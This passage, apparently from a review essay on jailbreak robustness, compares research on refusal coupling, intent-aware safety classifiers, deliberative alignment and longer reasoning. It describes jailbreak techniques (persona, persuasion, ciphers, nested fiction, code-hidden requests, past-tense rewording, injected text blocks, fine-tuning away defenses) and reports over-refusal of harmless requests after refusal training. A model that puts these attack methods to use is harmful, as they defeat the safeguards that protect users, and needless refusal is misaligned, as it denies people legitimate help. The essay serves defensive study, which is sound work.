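where m is a target level. With an invented target of 0.3, a persona attack that scores 0.4 for harm and −0.1 for refusal gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. A reworded request with the two scores swapped gets the same penalty for the missing harm signal. Harmless requests incur a penalty for any positive score. A similar penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, which extends the training past the opening words where Qi and colleagues found safety training concentrated. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its harmless replies close to the original model's.

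The formula raises the harm signal and the refusal signal separately and doesn't make either depend on the other, although the researchers call this coupling. If jailbreaks become rarer, the cause could be a stronger harm signal, a stronger refusal signal or a better link between them.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Ordinary refusal training used the same requests and refusals as coupling.

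| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Request hidden in code | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |

Against most attacks, coupling worked about as well as ordinary refusal training or better, and it led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests. On a second over-refusal test, the refusal rate was 8.1% with coupling, compared with 7.4% for the original model and 27.5% after ordinary refusal training. The average score on five tests of ability barely changed, from 66.8% to 67.0%.

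Breadth of data can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because the training data were the same. Ordinary refusal training seems to have taught a cruder rule from the same examples. This supports the generalization account but complicates the argument of Wei and colleagues, since what the training rewards matters as well as the breadth of the data. Some of the advantage on harmless requests may come from the term in the training objective that keeps replies to those requests from changing.

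The code attack best supports the capability account. Requests hidden in code barely activated either direction, so the training had little to strengthen, and the attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. The larger model was easier to attack at first but benefited more from the training, perhaps because it had a stronger harm signal to build on.

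The researchers tested static jailbreaks, none designed to defeat coupling. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the defense by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

### Teaching a classifier to name the intent

Training a model to work out what the user wants tests the capability account more directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paved with True Intents* with safety classifiers, which label a prompt as harmful or safe. For each of 1,275 difficult prompts, annotators wrote a sentence on what the user was trying to achieve and judged whether it was harmful.

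The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Both had to reason, state the intent and give a label. One earned its reward for a correct label in the right format. For the other, the reward was

format × label × length × intent,

where the intent score depended on whether another model judged the stated intent faithful to the annotator's. A wrong label made the whole product zero, however good the stated intent.

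The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The intent reward raised average F1 over five benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836, compared with 0.749 for the original model. But it did not improve F1 on WildGuardTest, the benchmark chosen to cover jailbreaks (0.871 without it, 0.863 with it). The largest gains were on real chatbot conversations and on a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Learning to state the intent faithfully seems to have helped the model avoid false alarms more than it helped it recognize disguised harmful prompts.

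Ferrao and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a simpler version of their model, trained to copy the annotators' intents and labels. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its 205 errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe. The intent it wrote for these prompts often repeated the cover story, which is the kind of error the capability account predicts.

Other errors had a different cause. The simpler classifier wrongly flagged 71 harmless chatbot prompts that the version with the intent reward labeled correctly. In six of these, the two versions wrote nearly the same intent but gave opposite labels. The simpler one had correctly identified the harmless goal, but alarming keywords apparently still determined the label. Six is a small number, but there may be more such cases, because the researchers counted only intents that shared most of their words. A model can evidently infer the intent and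 then fail to use it, even when it was trained to write the intent down first.

About 30% of the simpler classifier's errors persisted under all three methods that penalised mistaken intents, including the intent reward. These included disguised prompts and questions with both good and bad uses. The benchmarks were fixed, so nobody was adapting attacks to the classifiers. The results also concern filters, whereas a chatbot must both recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

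### Giving the model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that addresses both accounts at once. The company blamed jailbreaks partly on models having to answer instantly, with no time to reason, and partly on their having to guess the safety rules from labeled examples. Its method teaches the rules themselves:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
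2. Put the relevant safety rules in its instructions and collect replies whose reasoning refers to them.
3. Remove the rules from the instructions and train the model on those replies, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the rules, to improve the reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, o1 receives a request in a simple letter cipher, with an instruction not to print the decoded text. It decodes the request in its reasoning, writes that the user is trying to trick it, consults the policy and refuses. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 resisted known jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar situations.

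That example fits both the generalization account and the capability account, for the same reason as GPT-4's refusal after it wrote out an encoded request in English. The method also did not stop every attack, since the past-tense attack still worked on o1-preview, an early model in the same series.

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether unfamiliar attacks exceed a model's capability. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary refusal training, then attacked it with role-play templates, a cipher, persuasion and requests reworded in the past tense. The model resisted poorly when they sampled one reply per request. When they sampled 128 and counted only the safest, attack success fell by 60% on average. They concluded that the model had the knowledge to refuse, but refusal training did not get it to use that knowledge reliably.

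The sampling result only weakly supports that. A model that refused 2% of the time at random, without recognising anything harmful, would still refuse at least once in 128 replies for 92% of requests (1 − 0.98¹²⁸). It would be more useful to compare the results with those for harmless requests in the same disguises.

Their theoretical argument is more helpful. A standard result on learning from one kind of data and testing on another says, roughly, that

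error on new attacks ≤ error on familiar requests + d + λ.

Here d measures how differently the model represents new attacks and familiar harmful requests, and λ is the error that would remain even under the best rule available to the model. Jailbreaks succeed because d is large on the generalization account, and because λ is large on the capability account. The refusal-trained model's activations for the new attacks were mixed in with those for harmless requests. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a large d, caused by the model learning a shortcut. But λ would also be large if the activations no longer held any information about harm.

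They trained the model to reason through written guidelines before answering, and report that it resisted the unfamiliar attacks significantly better. They think reasoning helps the model use knowledge it already had. If so, an improvement from reasoning doesn't necessarily support the view that jailbreaks are a failure of capability.

### Thinking for longer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes models more resistant to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Longer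 reasoning also improved resistance to 35 known jailbreaks.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. For each level, the last row gives the share of prompts successful at other levels that also worked at that level.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
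| Prompts that carried over | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

These attackers did adapt, and the highest level of reasoning roughly doubled their work. Each level yielded only 20 successful prompts, so the differences among the middle levels mean little.

Extra reasoning made little difference against an attacking model that was free to rephrase harmful requests. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues explain that it often removed the harmful purpose, in one case by turning a dangerous question into a general one about online privacy. Answering the new question may have broken no rule. Such failures, like those from decomposition attacks, fit neither the generalization explanation nor the capability explanation.

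They also say that reasoning can help a model apply its rules to unfamiliar cases, but that the model still needs to have rules, know them, and tell instructions apart from other text. Reasoning doesn't always help even with unfamiliar cases. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than on typical ones.

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and found the opposite overall effect. With reasoning on, the success rate of attacks using optimised strings rose from 13% to 26% on one benchmark for the 8-billion-parameter model. Most other comparisons also showed an increase, though not all did. One attack's success rate on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 55%. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, because the example Yang gave the judges included a model's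 reasoning, so they could count harmful text there even if the final reply was safe.

Yang argues that the models usually detected that the requests were harmful, since about 80% of the harmful responses contained phrases associated with refusal. But the list of phrases included "never" and "is not", which appear in almost any long answer.

The content of the models' reasoning is a better clue. None of the Qwen3 reasoning that Yang examined contained an explicit safety check. Yang also tried starting the reasoning with two sentences that committed the model to checking for safety and refusing anything unsafe. With those sentences added, 69% of the reasoning contained such a check, and the success rate fell from 26% to 0.6%. Two sentences can't have given the model a new understanding of harm. But they may have made it refuse more requests of every kind, and Yang tested only harmful ones.

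The two studies may disagree because o1 had learned to reason about safety rules, while the Qwen3 models mostly reasoned about how to do the task. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models, including Qwen3. But it consistently made models less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning, since a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear.

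*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble the training data. In its experiments, reasoning helped already robust models the most, and differences in model size didn't explain this. If this holds for jailbreaks, reasoning can help earlier safety training work against more attacks but can't replace it. Reasoning would then help more if developers first trained the model on some attacked inputs.
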